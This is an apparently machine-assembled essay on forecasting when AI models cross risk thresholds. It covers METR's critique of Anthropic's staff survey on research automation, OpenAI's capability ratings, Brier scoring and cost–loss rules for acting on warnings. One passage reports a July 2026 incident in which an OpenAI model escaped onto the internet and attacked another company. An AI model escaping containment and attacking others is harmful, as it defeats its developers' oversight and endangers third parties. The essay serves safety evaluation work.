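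The wording was a smaller problem. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the stricter ASL-4 safeguards applied. The key question was in a table about abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this made people more likely to answer no. METR didn't measure the effect, which would mostly have changed the answers of people who were already close to 50%. If the survey had asked for percentages instead of ticked boxes, the wording could have lowered everyone's answer a little.

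METR also rated the selective follow-up as minor. It had read summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure on the five employees. But even neutral conversations can bias the count if they are held only with people who gave a particular answer. Suppose four of the 16 really think the chance is above 50%. One of the four misreads the question and ticks "unlikely", while two of the other twelve misread it and tick "likely". The first count is five. Contacting only those five corrects two answers and lowers the count to three, which is one too few. Contacting all 16 would also correct the third mistake and give the right count of four.

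Anthropic had a sensible reason to check answers that contradicted each other. The same check could have been useful for the 11 people who answered "unlikely". Estimates of the model's productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, and someone who reported a very large gain but thought replacement unlikely may also have misunderstood the threshold.

METR considered the sample of 16 a minor weakness. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff and all had answered no, the 95% confidence interval for the share of staff who would answer yes would still extend to 21%. With a sample of 130, the upper limit would be about 3%. Anthropic can survey that many people, since The State of AI mentions an internal poll of 130 research staff.

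Surveying more staff gives a better estimate of what staff believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs more accurate. Staff all use the same model and hear the same opinions from colleagues, so their errors are likely to be related. In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff also based their answers partly on their use of earlier versions of the model. METR asked Anthropic to describe what access people had and for how long.

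### Are staff calibrated about AI and their own work?

METR's remaining objection to the survey was that people may be bad at judging how AI affects their work. It based this on a trial it ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

| Effect of AI on the time taken | Change |
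|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

Even after doing the work, the developers were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. That error is relevant to the survey, but the 19% slowdown should not be read as the effect of current models. METR began a second trial later in 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR put little trust in these figures because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

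The trial is limited evidence about the survey, because estimating one's own speed is a different task from judging whether a model could replace a colleague. The developers also thought AI helped them more than it did. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, their answers would overstate what Opus 4.6 could do, whereas the dangerous error would be to understate it. The trial is a good reason to doubt the precision of staff estimates, but it gives no reason to think the true probability was higher than they believed.

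METR was especially sceptical about forecasts of how much a model could improve with better tooling when people hadn't used the model for long. This seems the stronger objection, because the survey asked about three months of work on tools that nobody had built yet, and the experimental set of tools had already more than doubled the model's performance on the code test.

### Why METR still agreed with the conclusion

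METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is some evidence that the risk was low, because so many people could have noticed. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which lowered METR's estimate of the risk but were not conclusive.

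METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence, so it did little to persuade the reviewers. A conclusion can be right even when the survey behind it is weak, but the later evidence doesn't show whether the staff were calibrated, because it fits probabilities of 0.5% and 45% about equally well.

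METR raised another objection, which better answer boxes would not fix. AI might speed up research dramatically before it can replace researchers, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while humans decide what to study. A perfectly accurate forecast about replacing an entry-level researcher could then miss the danger. The risk report also assumed, without giving an argument, that AI research can serve as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, and METR wanted it to defend that assumption.

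### Earlier and later surveys

In May 2025, Anthropic asked a handful of researchers whether Claude Opus 4 could do a junior researcher's job, and none thought it could. That November, it surveyed 18 people about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them very heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. None thought the model could fill an entry-level role. They reported a median productivity gain of 100% and a mean of 220%.

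The Opus 4.6 survey deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic explained that the heaviest users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't say much about what it can do. The median gain was again 100%, but the mean fell to 152%. Because Anthropic had asked different people, the lower mean doesn't suggest that the newer model was less useful. With so few answers, the mean also depends heavily on the extremes. If all 16 people gave an estimate, the 700% estimate contributed 44 of the 152 points, and the mean of the other 15 was about 115%.

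In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance of having one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not do so this time.

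The headline results rise from none of 16 respondents for Opus 4.6 to five of 18 for Mythos Preview, but most of that increase comes from the follow-up. Before Anthropic contacted anyone, five of the 16 (31%) had given one of the higher answers for Opus 4.6, compared with 28% for Mythos Preview. If the other 13 Mythos Preview respondents put the chance below 50%, and the one who said "already" meant 100%, the average for that model lies between 17% and 53%.

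The share hardly changed, which is odd because Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. With standard tools, it made the test code run 399 times faster, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. Perhaps neither model was close to replacing a researcher, in which case we would not expect the share to rise. The surveys were also so small that the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and they could easily have missed a real rise of 20 points.

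Anthropic had some evidence that a discussion would lower the numbers. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic looked into these claims, the contributions appeared real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. The Opus 4.6 follow-up had the same weakness.

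By then, the survey question no longer matched the threshold. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling it. Replacing one entry-level researcher is a much lower bar than replacing all of them. It also doesn't convert directly into a faster pace of progress, because Anthropic expects that doubling the pace would take far more than doubling each person's productivity. The median gain of 100% in the Opus 4.6 survey therefore didn't indicate that progress had doubled. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, which drew on conversations with staff and observation of their work, and treated the survey as supporting evidence.

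The next risk report, in August 2026, still depended on judgement. According to Webull, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements between models. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in the February report, a change in wording that nobody can score. An outside review like METR's could have tested the reasoning, but the trust with the power to request one had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

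### A question whose answers could be scored

A better survey would ask about an event that somebody can check, and would let staff answer with a number. The following version keeps the idea of replacing an entry-level researcher and the three months of tooling work, with an invented Model X that is ready on 1 December 2026:

*An outside organisation will pick 20 tasks at random from the week-long assignments that Anthropic gave to entry-level researchers between July and September 2026. Model X will attempt each task from the original instructions, with a copy of the company's files from the day the assignment began and the tools that Anthropic has built for it by 1 March 2027. It may put questions to a supervisor, as the researcher could. Three reviewers who have not been told which result is which will compare the model's work with the researcher's. Will at least two of the three prefer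 the model's work on eight or more of the 20 tasks? Give any probability from 0% to 100%, or tick "I cannot give one". If the organisation has not published all 20 comparisons by 1 June 2027, the question is void.*

Copying the files from the day the assignment began stops the model from finding the researcher's finished work. Using the original instructions keeps the ambiguity that staff said Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview handled badly. The pass mark is eight to allow for luck. If the tasks are independent, a model exactly as good as the researchers will pass about 87% of the time, and a model whose work reviewers prefer on only a quarter of such tasks will pass about 10% of the time.

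Two people who would both have ticked "unlikely" now get different scores. Suppose one says 2% and the other 45%. Their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.20 if the model fails, and 0.96 and 0.30 if it passes.

Staff should answer privately before they discuss the question. If Anthropic then wants to clear up misunderstandings, it should contact everyone, or a random selection, and publish the answers from before and after. A neutral survey title such as "Forecasts for Model X" would avoid revealing which answer the company expects.

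The test would miss some of what a researcher does, such as choosing a project or working on one for months. Reviewers might also recognise the model's style. The question is about replacement, so METR's concern about faster research without full automation would need a separate question.

A single outcome is little evidence of how well calibrated the staff are. Anthropic could collect more evidence by also asking for a separate probability on each of the 20 tasks, but the outcomes would all depend on the same model, and with a correlation of 0.3 they would provide only about as much evidence as three independent outcomes. Even if every forecast were close to 30% and the true rate were 60%, Anthropic would have to repeat the exercise for about seven models to detect the error, which would take more than a year at one model every two months.

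## Forecasts of threshold crossings and how they turned out

Few published forecasts give a probability that a model will cross a threshold, and even fewer have a settled outcome. The clearest example is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Four of its questions were about whether OpenAI would report higher risk ratings by the end of 2025.

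### Four questions about OpenAI's ratings

Under its original framework, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The questions concerned "pre-mitigation" ratings, which describe a model before safeguards are applied. The starting point was the 2024 model o1-preview.

| Category | o1-preview's rating | Rating in the question | Median probability | Settled as |
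|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High or higher | 40% | Void |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |

Two accounts of the survey differ on the starting ratings. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the organisers' progress update from May 2025, lists o1-preview as Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. The final report, which Epoch AI published with the organisers, reverses these ratings, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* matches the final report. The error didn't affect the forecasts, because the survey had already closed and each question named the rating that would count. If the update had been right, the answer to the cybersecurity question would have been yes before anyone forecast it.

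OpenAI allowed the release of models rated Medium, so only the CBRN and persuasion questions were about a level that called for stronger safeguards. The other two were about Medium ratings, and OpenAI soon gave both. The *o3-mini System Card* rated that model Medium for autonomy. The *Deep research System Card* (2025), published five weeks after the survey closed, gave a Medium in all four categories to deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports.

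### What three outcomes can show

The Brier score of the median forecasts on the three settled questions is

((1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.65)²) / 3 = 0.2575.

The survey did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Nearly two thirds of the total penalty came from the CBRN question.

If the three probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, the chance of three "yes" answers was 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or 11.7%. That is somewhat unlikely, but well above the usual 5% limit for rejecting a forecaster's calibration. The score is even less surprising, since perfectly calibrated forecasts would have scored 0.2575 or worse about 40% of the time, based on all eight possible combinations of outcomes.

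The result is not evidence of good calibration either. If each true chance had been 20 points higher than the median, at 80%, 50% and 85%, three "yes" answers would have had a 34% chance. That is only about three times their chance under perfect calibration, even though a 20-point error is large. Detecting an error of that size in forecasts of 50% takes 47 independent questions by the calibration test formula, or nearly 12 years at four questions a year.

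The independence assumption also matters here because all three questions concerned one company in one year. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the three probabilities allow, the chance of three "yes" answers would be 30%, the lowest of the three forecasts.

### The disputed biology question

The score depends heavily on the CBRN question, and the organisers changed their minds about how to settle it. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a new framework that dropped persuasion and replaced CBRN with a category for biology and chemistry only. Binksmith and colleagues wrote the following month that both questions would be settled as ambiguous, but the final report voided only the persuasion question and counted CBRN as a "yes".

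There is a reasonable case for "yes". The old High level covered a model that would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the new level as covering help that enables novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. These definitions are so close that a model at the new level would almost certainly have reached the old one. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the old standard for helping non-experts.

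One objection to answering "Yes" is that the question was whether OpenAI would *report* a pre-mitigation CBRN score of High, and OpenAI had stopped giving CBRN scores. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also describes the first designation in the new category as only a precaution. "Yes" is therefore a fair answer about what OpenAI would declare, but it doesn't establish whether any model had the ability by then.

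| Treatment of the two disputed questions | Questions scored | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN yes, persuasion void (final report) | 3 | 0.258 |
| Both void (expected in May) | 2 | 0.141 |
| CBRN no, persuasion void | 3 | 0.124 |
| CBRN yes, persuasion no | 4 | 0.233 |

The last row is possible because OpenAI had not reported a High score for persuasion before it dropped the category, so a judge who read the question literally could have answered "no". The same forecasts look slightly worse than uninformed guesses or much better, depending on which treatment is used.

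Deciding after the event how to score a question can also bias the record. If the organisers would have left the CBRN question void had OpenAI never declared a model High in biology, only a "yes" could have counted. If a forecaster gave 30% to a hundred questions under such a rule, every question that counted would resolve "yes", however good her judgement. The organisers may not have followed that rule, but they could have avoided the doubt by saying in May what would count as a "yes" under the new framework. They could also have published the score under each treatment.

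Eli Lifland, who was in charge of settling the questions, had also worked on the forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. Anonymity removes one incentive to settle questions in his own favour, but a judge with no forecasts of his own would be better.

Metaculus hosted copies of the questions, which might have provided a second opinion on the answers. It settled both the cybersecurity copy, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, and the autonomy copy, *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, as "yes", and neither answer was in dispute. The community forecast on the CBRN copy was 27% from six people and later 40% from nine, but it is unclear how Metaculus settled that question. The survey's own community contributed the copies, so a matching answer would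 not have been fully independent.

### OpenAI's warnings in words

OpenAI itself issued several warnings that a threshold was near, all without numbers. The table lists the main ones with the event that followed.

| Date | Level | OpenAI's wording | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | High, biology | Models are "on the cusp" | ChatGPT agent treated as High in July |
| June 2025 | High, biology | "We expect" upcoming models to reach it | The same designation, 29 days later |
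| December 2025 | High, cybersecurity | Each new model "could reach" it | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High in February 2026 |
| August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" | Astra designated Critical on 1 September |

OpenAI declared a crossing after every warning, but the first two warnings share a single outcome, so there are only three outcomes. If OpenAI's warnings meant a 60% chance, all three crossings would happen 22% of the time. If they meant 95%, all three would happen 86% of the time. The record is therefore only about four times as likely under the 95% reading as under the 60% reading.

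The warnings also had no deadlines. In February 2025, in a passage that Binksmith and colleagues quote, OpenAI expected models to cross the biology threshold "in the near future". The next major release did not cross it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* put both models below High in every category. If a reader had taken the February warning to mean an 80% chance, it would have failed with a three-month deadline, for a Brier score of 0.64, but succeeded with a six-month deadline, for a score of 0.04.

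By June, OpenAI's language was firmer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach High. This forecast was more useful than "near future" because it named a line of models, and within a month it proved right about the designation.

The December warning came after a sharp rise in test results. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, but did not say when it expected this or with which kind of model. The article also mentioned the June biology warning and stated that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'", but omitted that the rating was a precaution.

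OpenAI also makes the designations that its warnings forecast. A company that plans as though every new model could be High will probably designate one sooner than a company that waits for proof, regardless of what the models can do. When the warning is "cannot rule out", the forecast and the outcome are almost the same judgement, because failing to rule out a crossing is enough for a precautionary designation. A designation that follows such a warning is therefore much stronger evidence that the company is consistent than that it can predict abilities.

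An outsider may even think that the warning came too late. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute in July 2026, after an OpenAI model found an unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who came 14th in the 2025 survey, argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article suggests that it might not be Critical because the threshold could require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control over an operating system.

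A question about whether an OpenAI model would reach Critical by the end of July 2026 would have resolved "no" if it relied on OpenAI's declaration, and perhaps "yes" if it relied on an outside panel. That choice would change the score of a 20% or 80% forecast, but not of a 50% forecast.

### Forecasts of dates

Metaculus also asks when developers will first report particular levels. In July 2025 it opened questions on OpenAI's two levels in each category. Only one person had answered the biology and cybersecurity questions in the versions below.

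| Level | Forecast date | OpenAI's designation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | 14 April 2026 | 17 July 2025 | 9 months early |
| High, cybersecurity | 20 April 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 2 months early |
| Critical, cybersecurity | 23 April 2027 | 1 September 2026 | Nearly 8 months early |

The forecasts come from Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025) and *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025). All three designations came earlier than forecast, the biology one only 16 days after its question opened. All three would come early one time in eight if each forecast date had an even chance of being too late and the questions were independent. The same person may well have made all the forecasts, so this is a small piece of evidence about one forecaster.

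The remaining questions have later dates. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self improvement risk levels* (2025) had 45 forecasters, and their combined forecast was December 2028 for High and September 2031 for Critical. Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025) had three forecasters and an estimate of October 2027. Anthropic's current policy uses the levels CB-1 and CB-2 instead, so whoever settles that question may have to make the same kind of choice as the survey's organisers.

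### Benchmarks and biological risk

Forecasts about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are easier to settle because a developer cannot decide the answer by changing a definition. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 subject experts and superforecasters. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four results in AI.

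| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the probability of at least as much progress as occurred, a calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because fast progress surprises her as often as slow progress. With four independent questions, her average would be 24.6% or lower about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or lower only about 0.1% of the time. This comparison is fairer than averaging Brier scores as if these were four yes-or-no forecasts, which would be a mistake because it would count only things that happened.

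Those percentages exaggerate the evidence, since faster AI progress in general would raise all four results together. In the extreme case, the four results count as a single surprise, which the experts thought had about a one in four chance of happening and the superforecasters about one in ten. That still suggests that the superforecasters, in particular, expected AI to improve too slowly.

Across all 38 settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were much better than individual forecasts, but they did not beat the trend rule either. For an AI benchmark, an evaluator could therefore require a forecaster to beat a straight-line extrapolation before giving her much credit for expertise.

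The 2025 survey, whose respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress, did better on benchmarks.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
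| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. According to Epoch AI, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on each of the five benchmarks, close to the intended 80%, but only 58% did on revenue. Each benchmark had at least 127 ranges, but they were all checked against a single result, so the percentages are weaker evidence than the number of ranges suggests.

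Biology is a partial exception to the survey's general success. Epoch AI compares the 30% forecast with a Forecasting Research Institute study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models could help people. Both groups also estimated the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, meaning more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. When they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.7%.

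Outcomes show whether a forecast of when a model will pass the virology test was right, but they reveal little about whether the risk estimates were. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour an annual risk of 0.7% over one of 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.08 to 1. A forecaster could also be badly wrong about when the ability arrives and still be right about the danger that follows, or the reverse. The institute's tournament found no significant link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, so accuracy on the settled questions is little help in deciding whose risk estimate to trust.

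### One forecaster's record

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey and reviewed her answers in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about most of the benchmarks, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She judged that she had done "fine" on OpenAI's ratings.

In January 2026 she made ten predictions, covering an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She estimated about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) contains her interim judgements from 13 August.

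| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done | Not yet |
| Organising events | Unclear | Not yet |
| Making videos | Close | Not yet |
| Designing games | Probably done | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Done | Ambiguous |

If she is calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by 31 December. As of August, two of the easier tasks were clearly done, a third was probably done, and one of the harder ones was arguably done. These results are compatible with good calibration, and several months remain.

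Cotra's impression is that AI is reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. This is consistent with the tally, because a task with an 80% chance of being done by December will often be done well before then, and the tally counts a task completed in May the same as one completed on New Year's Eve. To test her impression, she would need forecasts for several dates, such as 40% by June and 80% by December.

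Her mathematics prediction also shows how much the judging of a single prediction can matter with so few cases. The harder task was to write a paper, from scratch, that a top journal or conference could publish. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told her that the systems could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she concluded that the prediction felt "beaten in spirit". Counting it as a success would bring the harder group's success rate to exactly one in five.

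She scored the predictions herself, with help from two AI models whose answers sometimes differed. That is a sensible way to review one's own thinking, but for a public test of calibration, an independent judge should score the predictions by their original wording.

### Whether the errors share a cause

Most of the large errors were in the same direction, with biology designations, hacking scores, Olympiad medals and revenue all coming sooner or rising higher than the typical forecaster expected. Exceptions include SWE-bench Verified, public concern and most of Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply sceptical of all technology. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the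 actual figure was 0.01 million.

The obvious explanation is that respondents generally underestimated AI progress. The survey's three "yes" answers are also connected by one family of models. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy and built deep research on an early version of o3. It describes ChatGPT agent, the first of its systems treated as High in biology, as part of the o3 family. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so early respondents could not take it into account. The three outcomes may therefore reflect one advance that many respondents did not foresee.

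But respondents do not seem to have badly underestimated progress in general, since they did not miss most of the benchmarks. Their medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. For the CBRN forecast, they also had to judge how far better test scores would translate into help for a novice, and what OpenAI would say about it. Many respondents doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI thinks this was the main reason for the low forecast.

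It also suggests that some respondents overrated OpenAI's incentive to underreport the risk. Some made a similar argument about Cybench, expecting developers not to publish high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. In biology, OpenAI did the reverse and declared a risk level without having shown that its model had reached it. A respondent who said 30% could have been right about the chance that a model would have the ability but wrong about how cautious the company would be.

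The two explanations call for different corrections. If forecasters underestimate what models can do, a 30% warning about a model's abilities should probably be higher. If they underestimate how readily developers declare a crossing as a precaution, only forecasts of declarations need to rise. The outcome of the CBRN question was a declaration, which either explanation could account for.

The survey also cannot show how large either correction should be. An evaluator could try to recalibrate the medians by adding a fixed amount to their log odds, which is Platt scaling with the slope held at 1. But because all three answers were "yes", the score keeps improving as the shift grows, and the best fit turns every forecast into 100%. A 30% forecast of the next declaration may well be too low, but replacing it with 40% or 60% would require other evidence.

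## Acting on a warning and validating the system that issues it

If a 30% forecast should have been 40%, the error matters to a developer or regulator only if correcting it would change what they do. That depends on what a precaution costs and how much harm it prevents.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would follow if the event happened. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while the precaution costs *C* whether or not the event happens. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* > *C*, or

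*p* > *C*/*L*.

This ratio is the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate it for Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the threshold is 60/600, or 10%. The boy should call them even when he is nearly 90% sure there is no wolf, so a sensible warning policy could produce many false alarms.

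A precaution that costs 3 units and prevents a loss of 10 has an action threshold of 30%, so a developer who receives a series of warnings stated at 25% does nothing. If the events actually happen 40% of the time, doing nothing costs an average of 4 units per warning, one more than the precaution would have cost. The developer loses that extra unit because the forecasts were too low.

| Stated probability | True probability | Developer's choice | Average loss from the error |
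|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | No precaution | 0 |
| 25% | 29% | No precaution | 0 |
| 25% | 40% | No precaution | 1 |
| 35% | 20% | Precaution | 1 |
| 60% | 90% | Precaution | 0 |

An error causes a loss only if the stated and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the action threshold. The loss is then *L* times the distance from the true probability to the threshold. Miscalibration therefore matters most near the threshold, where an error of a few points can change the decision, while a 30-point error elsewhere may be harmless.

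The rule assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevented only half the loss, the action threshold would double to 60%, and a correct 40% warning would no longer justify the precaution. When the warning is that a model has crossed a capability threshold, *L* is the average harm from treating a capable model as if it were harmless. That average includes models that would cause no catastrophe even when treated this way, which might be most of them.

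### Scores that reflect decisions

People who read the same warning may have different action thresholds. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) explain how the Brier score combines their losses. If costs are scaled so that *L* is 1, a user with action threshold *t* loses *t* by taking an unnecessary precaution and 1 − *t* by failing to take a necessary one, compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance. The Brier score is twice the average of these losses over all values of *t* from 0 to 1.

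If the forecast is *p* and the event happens, the users who failed to act are those whose threshold *t* is above *p*. Adding up their losses of 1 − *t* gives (1 − *p*)²/2, and doubling this gives the Brier score.

The 25% warnings come true 40% of the time, so only users with thresholds between 25% and 40% make the wrong choice. A user at 30% loses 0.10 per warning, and a user at 39% loses 0.01. Doubling the average loss over all thresholds gives 0.0225, which is the squared error, (0.40 − 0.25)².

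The Brier score averages over every threshold, so it can mislead a user who has only one. Forecaster C from the first section, who said 10% and 90% where the true rates were 20% and 60%, had the worst Brier score of the three forecasters. But for a user with *C* = 3 and *L* = 10, and so a threshold of 30%, C's forecasts are as useful as B's and more useful than A's. A user of A's constant 40% takes the precaution in all 100 cases and pays 300 units. A user of B's forecasts takes it in the 50 riskier cases for 150 units and suffers ten losses in the others, for a total of 250. C's user makes the same choices as B's and also pays 250. C's exaggeration harms only users with thresholds between 10% and 20% or between 60% and 90%.

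Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at each action threshold in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the user. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* describes a similar plot, the Brier curve, which also shows the thresholds at which poor calibration is most harmful.

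The logarithmic score averages the same losses with different weights. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weight at threshold *t* as proportional to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This weighting suits precautions that are much less burdensome than the harm, because people should take them at low probabilities.

If users can agree on a range of plausible thresholds, an evaluator can ignore thresholds outside it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) does this by moving every forecast outside the range to its nearest end before calculating the Brier score. It then subtracts a constant that is the same for all forecasters and rescales the result. For thresholds from 25% to 50%, B's and C's forecasts all become 25% or 50%. Before the subtraction, B and C both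 score 0.206, while A scores 0.240.

Restricting the Brier score to plausible thresholds reversed a ranking in Flores and colleagues' study of breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they offer a preventive drug, but most suggested thresholds lie between 1.66% and 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the other models (0.0415 against 0.0263), but the best score within that range (0.000545 against 0.000662).

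A change that is certain to improve the average score can still hurt particular users. *Probability Contracts* (2026) asked language models for probabilities in two ways and averaged the answers. Averaging guarantees an expected Brier score at least as good as that from picking one answer at random, but it led to decisions with higher losses in 3 of the 20 combinations of model and action threshold. Evaluators of threshold warnings should therefore publish the losses at several thresholds along with the overall score.

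A forecast's value to its user also depends on the base rate. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that forecasts are worth most to someone whose action threshold equals the base rate. At a 40% base rate, someone with a 40% threshold and no forecasts would pay 400 units over 100 cases whether she always took the precaution or never did. B's forecasts would save her 100 of those units. They would save only 50 for someone with a 30% threshold, who would otherwise always take the precaution.

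### False alarms and trust

Under the cost–loss rule, people act whenever the probability is high enough. In practice, they may ignore warnings after several false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that fewer people obey warnings when the warning threshold is lower. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the share of people who obey equals the threshold, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution is about 58%, whereas the cost–loss rule puts it near zero. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

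That figure depends heavily on how quickly people lose patience. With an action threshold of 1% and users who are only slightly intolerant of false alarms, the best warning threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% can cut average costs by more than half. When high probabilities are rare and users are very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain warnings, which are rare. These results are calculated for imagined users. Whatever the exact numbers, Roulston and Smith conclude that a forecaster who gives only a yes-or-no warning has to guess both the users' costs and their patience, and can avoid this by giving a probability and letting users decide.

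Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, tested how people respond to each kind of warning. In the main study, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the rest. They all knew the loss would happen half the time on average. Some also saw the exact probability for each round, some saw a recommendation based on it, some saw both and some saw neither.

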